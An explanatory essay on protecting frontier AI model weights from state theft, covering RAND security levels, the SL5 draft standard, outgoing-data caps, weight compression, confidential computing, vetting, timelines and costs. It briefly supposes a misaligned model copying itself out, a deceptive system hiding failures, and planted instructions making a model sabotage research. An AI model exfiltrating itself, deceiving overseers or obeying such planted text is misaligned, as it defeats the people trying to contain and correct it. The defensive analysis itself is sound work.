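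Mozilla's figures imply that the gap is closing. The length of tasks that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. The trends probably won't last that long if open-weight developers rely on distillation, because a model can't easily overtake others by learning from their answers.

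All these estimates compare publicly available models. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the real lag behind the frontier is longer. But unless governments or companies stop publishing weights, guarding a particular model can keep its abilities from the rest of the world for months, not years.

### Which thefts are still worth preventing

The benefit of stealing a model is how much sooner the thief gets its abilities. Suppose a company uses a new model privately for two months before selling it, and a thief needs two months to get a stolen copy running. The table shows how much time the thief would gain over waiting for the first comparable open-weight model.

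| When the theft happens | General ability (3-month lag) | Hacking (7-month lag) |
|---|---|---|
| The day training ends | 3 months | 7 months |
| The day the model goes on sale | 1 month | 5 months |
| Three months after it goes on sale | None | 2 months |

An expensive defence is therefore hardly worthwhile for old models, but it is for new ones, particularly for abilities in which open-weight models are furthest behind. Five to seven months of exclusive or nearly exclusive access to a frontier hacking model would be valuable to a spy agency, because software makers would still be using the same model to find and fix their flaws. A biological weapons project would probably take longer than that, so the theft would speed it up rather than make it possible, unless open-weight developers remove the relevant knowledge from their models.

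The case for securing weights is strongest for models that a company has decided not to release at all. Outsiders can't jailbreak such a model or train on its answers, and open-weight developers have to match it on their own. This would be true of a developer that paused with a model able to automate AI research. A state with plenty of chips could erase most of that developer's lead by stealing the model, though a criminal group with little computing power would hardly affect the race by doing the same.

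Guarding those weights would not be enough to keep the lead, because a well-funded rival could still hire or bribe people who know how the developer made the model. The rival would then have to train its own model, which takes chips and time that a thief with the finished weights does not need. Securing the weights therefore gives the leader at most that extra time, and less the more easily its methods leak.

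## How the strongest protection works

A company that wants to protect its weights from a leading state has to assume that some of its defences will fail. The state may have a spy on the staff, or know of software flaws that nobody else has found. The strongest designs therefore combine several defences, and are meant to make the weights hard to copy even for an attacker who gets past most of them.

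### From SL3 to SL5

At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, through a system that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. By comparison, Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading companies could interact with weights. RAND gives no lower numbers for SL4 and SL5, but those levels restrict what each person can do. At SL4, no one person or pair can physically reach the machines without further approval. At SL5, nobody, however senior, works on them alone.

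The interfaces to the weights also become narrower. At SL3, staff use software that accepts only certain requests, such as sending the model some text and receiving its answer. SL4 moves this job to specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. Because this hardware has only a few functions, engineers can check all of it, and it offers fewer openings than an ordinary computer, where an attacker who breaks in can do almost anything. SL4 also requires a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that handles the weights, so that an intruder can't use several stolen accounts to propose and approve a change overnight.

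At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside a sealed device. The device would be a version of the hardware security module, which stores a secret key and uses it without revealing it. RAND's version would hold a whole model, which it could run and fine-tune, but it would have no way to output the weights. A company could therefore sell access to the model while keeping it at SL5. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

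RAND also asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if the company believes it would protect the weights after every other layer had failed. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer. The chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. But layers may share a weakness, such as an administrator who controls several of them. If there is a 5% chance that one weakness defeats every layer, the figures become 29%, 11% and 5%. At SL5, nearly all the remaining risk would then come from the shared weakness, so adding more layers would hardly help.

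### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

RAND's lists don't show how all these measures would fit together in a working company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed design. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consulted security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The draft covers only the measures that need the longest preparation. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

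Such a company would develop and run its protected models on a network with no outside connection, so customers could not use them. An earlier talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), left open whether a company could keep running models at SL5. The draft allows it, but only for internal work. This would suit a developer that has paused while holding a powerful unreleased model.

Isolation stops hackers from reaching the models over the internet, but people can still carry something in or out, and suppliers can still deliver compromised equipment. RAND cites a case in which saboteurs got malicious software into Iran's centrifuge plant through its suppliers.

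Inside the isolated network, the weights sit in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. Only work that needs the weights takes place there: training, running and fine-tuning the model, and studying its internal processing. The machines in an enclave run only programs that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write and run new code there. AI agents may design experiments, but the experiments run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with few privileges.

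So neither an employee nor an AI agent can write a program that copies the weights and run it without approval. An attacker could still exploit a flaw in an approved program, or get a harmful one past the reviewers. Large programs make both easier. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software. For this reason, Thiergart wants companies to radically simplify their systems.

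The same barriers would hinder a misaligned model that tried to copy itself out. Thiergart does not believe any system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but thinks strong containment could allow time to find better solutions. The draft standard does not yet include measures specifically for misaligned AI.

The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Entrances have two interlocking doors so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. The draft would put enclave machines in shielded racks to protect against side-channel attacks. The racks would weaken the machines' radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, though Thiergart and colleagues are not sure this much shielding is necessary.

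### How fast data should be able to leave

If attackers defeat all these defences and get a program running inside an enclave, they still have to get the weights out. The draft therefore calls for hardware that limits how much data can leave, whatever the software does. This works because a frontier model's weights are very large, while its useful outputs can be very small.

Sending a 2-terabyte model out would take about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second and about six years at 10 kilobytes a second. A thief may be able to shorten this by compressing the model first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model about sixteen-fold, and its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The same compression would cut the 23 days to about a day and a half and the six years to about five months.

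Nobody has shown how far a frontier model could be compressed. In a less thorough test, the score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at roughly ten-fold compression. But Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, and suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters, though they did not fully test that model's abilities after compression. RAND had advised companies to treat their weights as at most a tenth of the file's size, and preferably smaller, but the sixteen-fold result makes a tenth look too optimistic.

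The table shows how long it would take to copy out a 2-terabyte model under different caps. RAND suggests the two annual limits as examples, with 1% for one kind of interface at SL3 and 5% for all connections together at SL4.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full file | Compressed 16-fold | If 100-fold were possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | A day and a half | 6 hours |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6 years | 5 months | 23 days |
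| 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |
| 1% of the weights a year | 100 years | 6 years | 1 year |

At SL5, RAND adds a limit of 50 gigabytes a month on all data leaving the isolated network, including data on disks and paper. That is surprisingly high, since a 2-terabyte model compressed sixteen-fold could be taken out in two and a half months. The main protection is that several people must review and approve anything that leaves.

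The draft standard gives no figure for the cap. A company could calculate one by dividing the compressed size of the weights by how long they need to stay safe. To protect a 2-terabyte model for two years, the cap would have to be about 2 kilobytes a second if the weights could be compressed sixteen-fold, or about 0.3 kilobytes a second if they could be compressed a hundred-fold. The company would also have to lower the cap whenever it built a smaller model of similar ability, and the method would stop working if very capable models became small enough.

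Such low caps leave little room for legitimate work. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 200 bytes a second, so a cap of 2 kilobytes a second would allow the output of only about ten agents. A company that wanted a million agents to do its research would have to keep almost everything they wrote inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results, or sending out only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out.

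Some of RAND's experts thought caps would be extremely useful and interfere little with legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Which view is right probably depends on the company's business. A low cap is workable for a company that needs short research results from a secret model, but not for one that sells video to millions of people.

A cap also gives the company more time to notice a theft. Brown and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the defender has the same chance of detecting the thief every day. If that chance is 0.1%, a thief has about an 87% chance of going unnoticed for the five months it takes to copy out the compressed file at 10 kilobytes a second. The full file would take six years at that speed, and the chance of going unnoticed for that long is only 10%. If better monitoring raised the daily chance of detection to 1%, the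 thief would have a 23% chance of getting the compressed file out unnoticed.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress, but made them only 3 to 10% harder. They had more success with hidden marks that record where and when a copy was made. The marks survived ordinary further training, though the researchers did not test them against someone trying to remove them. An investigator would also need the stolen weights to read the marks, so the marks would do little against a state that kept its copy private.

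### Keeping weights encrypted while chips use them

A company can encrypt its weights on a disk or during transfer, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the weights readable only inside a protected part of the hardware, which the operating system and the server's administrators cannot inspect.

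The company must also make sure it gives the decryption key to the right machine. When the chip starts, it records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a secret that its manufacturer built in. A key server checks the signature, compares the record with a list of approved software, and releases the key only if both checks pass. The chip can then decrypt the weights and run the model. It encrypts the results before the rest of the machine can read them.

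RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important. It would protect the weights from a dishonest administrator or a hacker who had taken over the server, but it would not stop a rival from distilling the model. The company must trust the chip's manufacturer, since an attacker who altered the chip during production could bypass the other protections.

Current chips meet only some of the SL5 draft's requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so an attacker who breaks the processor's protection may be able to reach the weights. Commercial suppliers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, which is a serious gap if the attacker is a spy with physical access to the machine. The draft calls for AI chips that shut out the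 rest of the server by themselves, encrypt everything they send to one another and detect tampering.

An attacker who controls the server might run even approved operations in an order that leaks something none of them would leak alone, and current products have no mechanism to prevent this. One possible solution is Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 in which the chip checks that operations follow an approved sequence. A company could also combine many small operations into a few larger programs and check each program as a whole. This would be more work for its engineers, but the company would not have to wait for a chipmaker.

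### Staff, suppliers and links between sites

Thiergart and colleagues are less sure about the parts of the design that depend on judging people and data. The draft sorts staff into five levels, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level can enter the protected areas without an escort, and there must always be at least two of them. Two people, at least one of them from the top level, must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

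Two-person rules help most when few people have access. Suppose each employee has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, as in Dean's forecast. Among 100 employees, there is a 39% chance of at least one spy and a 9% chance of at least two. Among 20, those chances fall to about 10% and 0.4%. Two spies would also need to be on duty together to get around the rule. But a foreign agency would try to recruit people who work together, so the true risk from pairs is higher than these figures.

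The rules would be hard to follow in a large data centre. Hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST. Under the SL5 draft, every outside technician repairing it would need an escort from the top level.

Companies are also limited in how well they can vet their staff. They can collect detailed histories, interview references and require people to report foreign contacts, but they can use only sources lawfully open to private employers. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether this is enough to stop a leading state from placing a spy, or whether the government would have to help. Thiergart thinks ordinary American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, which also employs many foreign citizens. Privacy laws in states such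 as California may restrict how companies monitor staff after hiring them.

Suppliers present a similar problem. The draft asks companies to inspect important parts for tampering, using X-rays and other tests, and to test the security features on a sample of AI chips. Testing a sample would reveal a fault that affected every chip, but could easily miss a few that somebody had altered. If 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 had been altered and the company tested 1,000 at random, it would have about a 10% chance of testing any of the altered ones.

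Incoming data is also a risk. An attacker could poison the training data or hide instructions in a document that make a model sabotage research. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a separate area until automated tools have screened it, with people reviewing at least some of what the tools flag. But they admit that today's tools are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that solving the problem will take a research breakthrough. Until then, a company has to plan for the possibility that the model inside its enclave is acting on an attacker's behalf. The cap on outgoing data would still limit how much such a model could send out.

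The last major open question is whether a company can safely connect distant sites. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, and Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to do this. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept traffic on such links. The SL5 draft allows encrypted links between ordinary parts of the isolated network, with two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. It forbids direct network links between weight enclaves, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks.

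This restriction could make it impossible to train one model across several sites in the usual way, which requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of exchanging updates once a day by courier, but call it speculative. They would reconsider the restriction if someone could show that long-distance links can withstand attacks by a leading state.

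### What exists in late 2026

The draft borrows heavily from the standards of governments, which already use isolated networks, shielded rooms and two-person rules. But Guo and Tomlinson (July 2026) found no established standards specifically for AI data centres, which are far larger than the rooms the government standards were written for.

AI companies have adopted some of the measures that are specific to weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights, though it called these controls preliminary. Chips that support confidential computing are on sale. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use confidential computing when running models for customers. They describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and everyday use. For example, security staff still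 lack good ways to monitor a protected system or investigate an incident inside it. Most of the work also concerns running models, although training exposes the same weights and more of the company's methods.

| Part of the design | Stage reached | Still missing for SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks and shielded rooms | In government use | Experience at the scale of an AI data centre |
| Cap on outgoing data | Early versions in use | A tested figure for frontier models |
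| Confidential computing | On sale | Resistance to physical attack, and wider use in training |
| Chips that check the order of operations | Research prototype | A commercial product |
| Sealed device that holds a whole model | Specified only | A working device |
| Screening of hostile data | Weak tools exist | Tools that work against skilled attackers |

A company could therefore start straight away on the buildings, the staff rules and a strict cap. It can't add the missing chip features itself, because manufacturers have to design them in, which takes years.

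## Why top-level security must start before the evidence is in

A company that decided today to protect its weights from the most capable states probably could not do so before 2028, whatever it spent. Some of the work depends on chipmakers' schedules, construction and possibly new laws, which extra money does little to speed up. The company would therefore have to begin while still unsure whether it needed the protection.

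### The slow parts

Security features inside AI chips may take the longest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long it would take to produce hardware that lets countries check how others use their AI chips. Much of that hardware would also help to protect weights. Adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips or servers would take an estimated one to three years. Producing new chips with stronger security, and replacing the old chips in data centres, would take an estimated two to five years.

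AI companies can also miss their chance to influence a chip's design. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies have to approach chipmakers before the basic design is settled. If a chipmaker settled a new design every two years, a company that asked a month too late would wait almost two years for the next opportunity.

Secure data centres take a long time to build because the shielding goes into the walls, floor and ceiling, and security also affects the choice of site and the layout. A company that builds only ordinary data centres in 2026 and 2027 may have nowhere to put the models it needs to protect in 2028. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo proposes that the American government first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small pilots that can run models but not do the main part of their training, and only then build full-size ones. Each step depends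 on what people learn from the one before, so they can't all happen at once.

To find trusted suppliers, a company has to know where every important part comes from. A server maker buys parts from other firms, which buy from others, and the draft SL5 standard's requirements are meant to apply to all of them. If the company doesn't trust the only firm that makes a part, someone has to set up an alternative. Nevo suggests that the government might pay for domestic production of the most critical parts, or keep reserves of them. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to move the whole supply chain to America, so companies would need other defences to make up for parts they could not fully trust.

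The company first has to find investigators, who then need time to vet each person. A team that completed ten thorough investigations a week would need about two years to vet the 1,000 employees who Dean assumed could interact with weights, but only ten weeks to vet 100. Giving fewer people access is therefore the quickest way to shorten the vetting, although the company then has to reorganise its research so that everyone else can work without the weights.

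Legal authority is the hardest part to schedule. If private vetting can't keep out a leading state's spies, Thiergart and colleagues think companies might need classified government contracts, access to government information or new legislation. Nevo thinks better screening may require exceptions to employment law, and cites the US nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent. Lawmakers could take years to pass such exceptions, if they pass them at all.

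| Part | Estimated time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processor and case for existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Design and testing |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years | Chip design, then replacement of old chips |
| Shielded data centres | Years | Pilots have to come before full-size buildings |
| Trusted suppliers | Years | Checks on firms far down the supply chain |
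| Vetted staff | Years for the whole programme | Investigators, and changes to how research works |
| Legal authority | Unknown | Lawmakers have to agree |

Only the chip estimates are supported by numbers. Thiergart and colleagues say only that companies must plan years ahead for the buildings, suppliers and staff.

A company can reach top-level security sooner by starting the slow parts at the same time. If chips took five years, buildings three and a new law two, the work would take five years with everything started at once, and ten if each part began only after the previous one was finished. RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before paying for the next, but says that a company that needs several levels within a few years may have to start the slow measures early.

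### Where the five-year estimate comes from

The often-repeated claim that SL5 would take five years comes from the summary of RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The summary says that developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". It gives five years as an example, without an accompanying calculation, and the study's conclusion says only that some of the work may take years.

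Other people dropped the "e.g." when they repeated the figure. SecurityWeek reported that the measures could take five years to implement. A summary of Ladish's talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* mentions five years of research and development, which leaves out the time needed to deploy the results. Scher and Thiergart cite the RAND study for the vaguer claim that such security could take many years. All of these rely on the same study, so together they are no stronger evidence than the original example.

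The estimate of two to five years for new chips is better evidence, because it concerns a specific piece of work. The SL5 Task Force has a similar timetable. It started in March 2025 and wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, about three to five years later. RAND's five years, counted from May 2024, would end in May 2029. But the two dates are not independent, because the Task Force took its definition of SL5 from RAND, and three senior security specialists, Jason Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, contributed to both projects.

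The Task Force's dates are also targets, not forecasts. Thiergart, one of its leaders, said in May 2025 that the work needed to happen within one or two years and was probably about three years late. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems have started to automate AI research.

The Task Force wants companies to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding that they need it. It does not expect them to work under SL5 all the time from 2028.

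### How long the weights would be exposed

The harm from starting late depends on how much warning a company gets. A company is exposed while it has a model that needs SL5 but has not yet finished building SL5:

*years exposed = build time − warning time − head start (never below zero)*

Build time is how long it takes to build SL5 security from nothing. Warning time is the time between the company's decision to act on the evidence and the arrival of the first model that needs SL5. The head start is the part of the work the company had already done when it made that decision.

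Suppose top-level security takes four years to put in place and the company gets one year of warning. If it starts only when the warning comes, it is exposed for three years. If it has already done three and a half years of the work and only a six-month activation remains, it is not exposed.

| Head start | 6 months of warning | 1 year of warning | 2 years of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years exposed | 3 years | 2 years |
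| 2 years | 1.5 years | 1 year | None |
| 3.5 years | None | None | None |

Exposure does not make theft certain. If a state had a 20% chance of stealing the weights in each year of exposure, its chance over three years would be about 49%.

A company loses warning time while it decides whether to act. If it has a year's warning and spends eight months arguing about what the evidence means, only four months remain. Even if top-level security takes just six months to activate, the company will be exposed for two months. It could avoid some of this delay by writing down in advance what evidence would make it act.

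### Why the evidence may come too late

Evidence that a model is dangerous often comes from testing the finished model, when its weights already exist. For example, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI said Astra had reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity and would soon be released broadly. OpenAI may have expected this from earlier models' scores, but a trend is easier to dispute than tests showing that a finished model can break into well-defended systems.

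The warning time can be negative. If a company uses a new model for two months before a test shows what it can do, the weights have already gone two months without the protection they needed. If activation then takes six months, the total exposure is eight months. Nevo suggests using the pilot data centres as emergency facilities for such models.

Evidence that alignment is hard may come even later. If models behave well for as long as people can check them, the first clear sign of trouble could be a failure in a system that is already very capable, and a deceptive system might hide that failure. A company that waited for such a sign would start work on SL5 just when it wanted to pause, with its most valuable model already on its servers.

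A company can start work on top-level security without knowing whether alignment is hard, but it needs some reason to think its models will become capable enough for a leading state to mount a top-priority operation to steal them.

Automated AI research would also shorten the warning time. Suppose a company sees worrying evidence when the dangerous model is a year away at the current pace of research. If AI then doubles the pace, the model is six months away, but a shielded building still takes about as long to construct. Thiergart and colleagues mention that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If automated researchers arrived early that year and SL5 became available in the middle of 2029, the weights would be exposed for more than a year even though the Task Force had met its target.

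### Paying for the slow parts first

Nevo recommends optionality instead of moving everything to SL5 now. Optionality means doing the slow preparations in advance, so that a company can switch on a high security level quickly if it needs to. The company would agree security features with chipmakers, build a shielded site, check its suppliers and set up a vetting programme. It would put off steps that disrupt daily work, such as disconnecting the network and removing most researchers' access.

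Preparing for SL5 is cheaper than fully deploying it because much of the cost of SL5 comes from working under it. Suppose (with invented figures) that preparation costs $10 billion and working under SL5 costs another $10 billion a year, mostly in lost productivity. A company that worked under SL5 for the next four years would pay $50 billion in total. A company that only prepared would pay $10 billion if it never needed SL5, and $20 billion if it needed SL5 only in the fourth year.

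Nevo says that optionality does not in itself slow down AI progress. That is roughly right, although the preparations take up the time of chip designers and security engineers who could be doing other work. An option also loses value if nobody maintains it. Vetted staff leave, chips age, and a building that has never held a frontier model may not work as planned when the company needs it. Nevo's pilots would help because they would run real work for government clients.

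Whether the preparations are worth $10 billion depends on how likely the company is to need them, how much they reduce the risk of theft, and how much damage a theft would do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company will need SL5, and that in that case the preparations cut the chance of theft by 30 percentage points, say from 50% to 20%. They are worth buying if

*0.20 × 0.30 × loss from theft > $10 billion*

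which is true for any loss above about $167 billion. If the chance of needing SL5 were only 5%, the loss would have to be above $667 billion. Switching SL5 on would also cost money. If that came to $20 billion, the company would have a 20% chance of paying it, so the expected bill would rise to $14 billion and the break-even loss to about $233 billion.

Anthropic's figures for biological weapons give some idea of whether a theft could do that much damage. Its estimate of the expected damage from another Covid-19 suggests that each added percentage point of risk costs about $200 billion. Its high estimate of the risk over a decade is 1 in 50. A theft that doubled that risk would add two percentage points, or $400 billion in expected damage. Its lowest inputs give a 1 in 20,000 chance for ten groups, and doubling that would add only about $1 billion.

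Considering biological weapons alone, the preparations could be an excellent investment or a poor one. But a stolen model could also help with hacking and repression, and if alignment is hard, the theft could make a careful developer lose its lead. Anyone who thinks losing that lead would add even one percentage point to the risk of human extinction will find $167 billion a low threshold. Most of these losses would fall on people outside the company, so the preparations may be worth buying for society but not for the company.

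### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography is a recent test of whether early preparation helps. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing the problem requires switching to different methods. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and kept the details secret.

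Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of the country's most sensitive systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found do not affect the American post-quantum standards.

The replacement was ready because people had started working on it long before, for a different reason. NIST, the American standards agency, began searching for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, although no quantum computer could yet break the encryption in use. If NIST had waited for the December findings and then taken as long, the standards would have arrived in 2034.

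With the standards in place, companies could move to quantum-resistant encryption faster. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order earlier in the year had already moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and that Google had set itself a deadline of 2029. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, supported an even faster move.

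The public had only about four months of warning before the NSA's advisory. The warning came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened a proposed post-quantum signature method, but neither affected any system in use. If the whole job, from the first search for new methods to the last upgrade, takes ten years, starting it at the warning would leave systems exposed for more than nine and a half years. If only six months of upgrades remained when the warning came, systems would be exposed for two months.

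Even a short exposure can do lasting harm. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A company that changes its encryption in 2027 can't protect messages an adversary recorded in 2026, just as it can't take back a stolen model.

Experts disagreed about what the NSA knew. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common kind of encryption, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified other methods. But both want organisations to move quickly, and organisations can do so without settling the disagreement. AI developers likewise don't need to settle whether alignment is easy or hard before securing model weights.

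Reaching SL5 is harder than changing cryptography. The SL5 standard is still a preliminary draft, while NIST's cryptography standards are complete. SL5 also requires new buildings and chips, whereas many systems can change their cryptography through a software update. Cryptography in hardware is slow to change too, and Hurst points out that government operators may have to keep equipment running for decades.

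The findings also partly support waiting. Anthropic and OpenAI cut years from their schedule once they had a strong reason to, so some of the time in any security plan may be delay that an emergency would remove.

### Reasons to wait

The best reason to put off the work may be that AI could soon do much of it. In AI 2027, Dean allowed only about 12 months to move from SL3 to SL5 with top-priority government support. If that is right and companies get a year of warning, nobody needs to start early. The security specialists Dean polled gave some support to a longer schedule, as they tended to think SL5 would take more than six months even with that level of support.

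But AI will speed up some parts of the work far more than others. According to Nevo, leading AI companies can have codebases of up to billions of lines, and AI systems could check and rewrite these much faster than people can. They can do less to speed up manufacturing chips, replacing old ones, or passing a law. If AI cut the software work from three years to three months but the chips still took four years, SL5 would still take four years. So it makes sense to start on the chips and buildings now and leave much of the software for later.

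The warning could also come too late, as it does in the scenario, where the theft itself helps persuade the government to step in. If Dean's 12 months of work started only after a theft, the company's next models would be exposed for up to a year.

Relying on AI labour is riskier if alignment is hard. The systems capable enough to build SL5 would be among those the company needed to contain, and it could not be sure they had built the defences honestly. People would have to check the work, which would use up some of the time the AI systems had saved.

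Another reason to wait is that early designs may become obsolete. The cap on outgoing data, for example, would give less protection if small models became very capable, and a sealed device built for one kind of model may not be able to run the next. If this waste meant that the preparations cut the risk of theft by 21 percentage points instead of 30, the break-even loss would rise from $167 billion to about $238 billion. This would change the decision only if the expected loss from a theft were between those two amounts. A company can limit the waste by starting with things that almost any design would need, such as guarded buildings and vetted staff, and by making the rest easy to replace.

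Post-quantum cryptography has a similar problem. In the week of the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind the two main post-quantum standards. Otto reports that the method does not break the standards in practice but left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Valsorda calls the result completely theoretical and still wants everyone to adopt the standards as soon as possible. According to Otto, the NSA stressed in its advisory that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength.

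### Attackers with AI

AI also helps attackers, so defences that could stop a leading state today may not stop it in 2029. In May 2025, Thiergart described how somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People had considered that a fairly high bar for a model. Astra went much further in OpenAI's tests in 2026.

Attackers and defenders can use similar models to search for the same flaws, but attackers can act more quickly on what they find. A defender has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. If both sides find a flaw on the same day and the fix takes 30 days to reach every machine, the attacker has up to a month to use it. Nevo also expects defenders to adopt AI tools more slowly, because they need evaluations, approvals and coordination before putting a tool into a critical system.

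Defenders may do better in the long run, since they can search their own code before they release it, and every flaw they fix leaves one fewer for attackers to find. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the two companies supported an open letter in August whose signatories predicted more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months. The signatories also said that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up over years, and urged them to use this "defenders' window".

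Better hacking tools most threaten defences that depend on flawless software. They help less against an isolated network, a hardware limit on outgoing data or a rule that nobody works on the machines alone. The slow, physical parts of SL5 should therefore keep more of their value as attackers get better AI, although AI might also help a state decide whom to bribe.

The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses would have been worth stealing, because a state with a copy could have searched for the same weaknesses and told nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models, but they can't move these models to SL5 now because nobody has built it. If the models already need that protection, they will go without it until at least 2028 on the Task Force's schedule.

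## What high security costs and who will pay for it

The two main estimates of the cost of top-level security (SL5) are both rough. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but said the guess was not well calibrated. Nevo thinks full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars. Neither shows a calculation. It is unclear whether either figure accounts for slower research, which may matter more than the spending to a company that wants to stay ahead.

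### Large sums, but small beside current investment

If security takes a third of the budget, a company has to do a third less of everything else or raise its budget by half. But Ladish guessed that share in February 2024, when AI companies were much smaller, and it may fall as they grow. Guards, escorts and shielded racks cost more as a company grows, but designing a secure chip or rewriting a piece of software costs about the same whatever the company's size.

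Suppose Ladish was right in 2024 that security would take a third of the company's budget, and every cost that grows with the company has since grown tenfold. If all the security costs were fixed, they would now take about 5% of the budget. If half were fixed, they would take 22%, and if none were, they would still take a third.

Nevo's figure of $30 billion for secure data centres is small compared with what the largest technology companies are investing. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026). The secure data centres would take 4% of that total of about $740 billion. Much of the $30 billion would buy chips, power and buildings that an ordinary data centre needs anyway.

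OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing from these larger companies, would find the sum harder to pay. Security can also reduce how much work chips do. Guo and Tomlinson want data centres to log every contact with sensitive data, and warn that doing this without slowing the machines will be hard. If monitoring and encryption used 5% of a $50 billion data centre's capacity, replacing it would cost about $2.5 billion.

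### Slower research and fewer people

The other costs come from working under the rules, and it is harder to put a price on them.

| Cost | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slower research | Isolated networks and reviews of new code | Each experiment takes longer |
| Fewer people with access | RAND's limit of 100 people running code on the weights at SL3 | About 900 of the 1,000 staff in Dean's estimate need another way to work |
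| Smaller training runs | The SL5 draft's ban on network links between weight enclaves | A company with three equal sites can use only a third of its chips for its largest run |
| Harder customer service | No outside connection to the protected models | The company can sell only models that it keeps at a lower level |
| Intrusive vetting | Background checks, reports of foreign contacts, monitoring at work | Some good candidates fail the checks or refuse the job |

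Anthropic has tried to measure the first of these costs. In February 2026 it planned a small mock research environment to see how its work would change under extreme security, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). In May it postponed the first deadline by four and a half months so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

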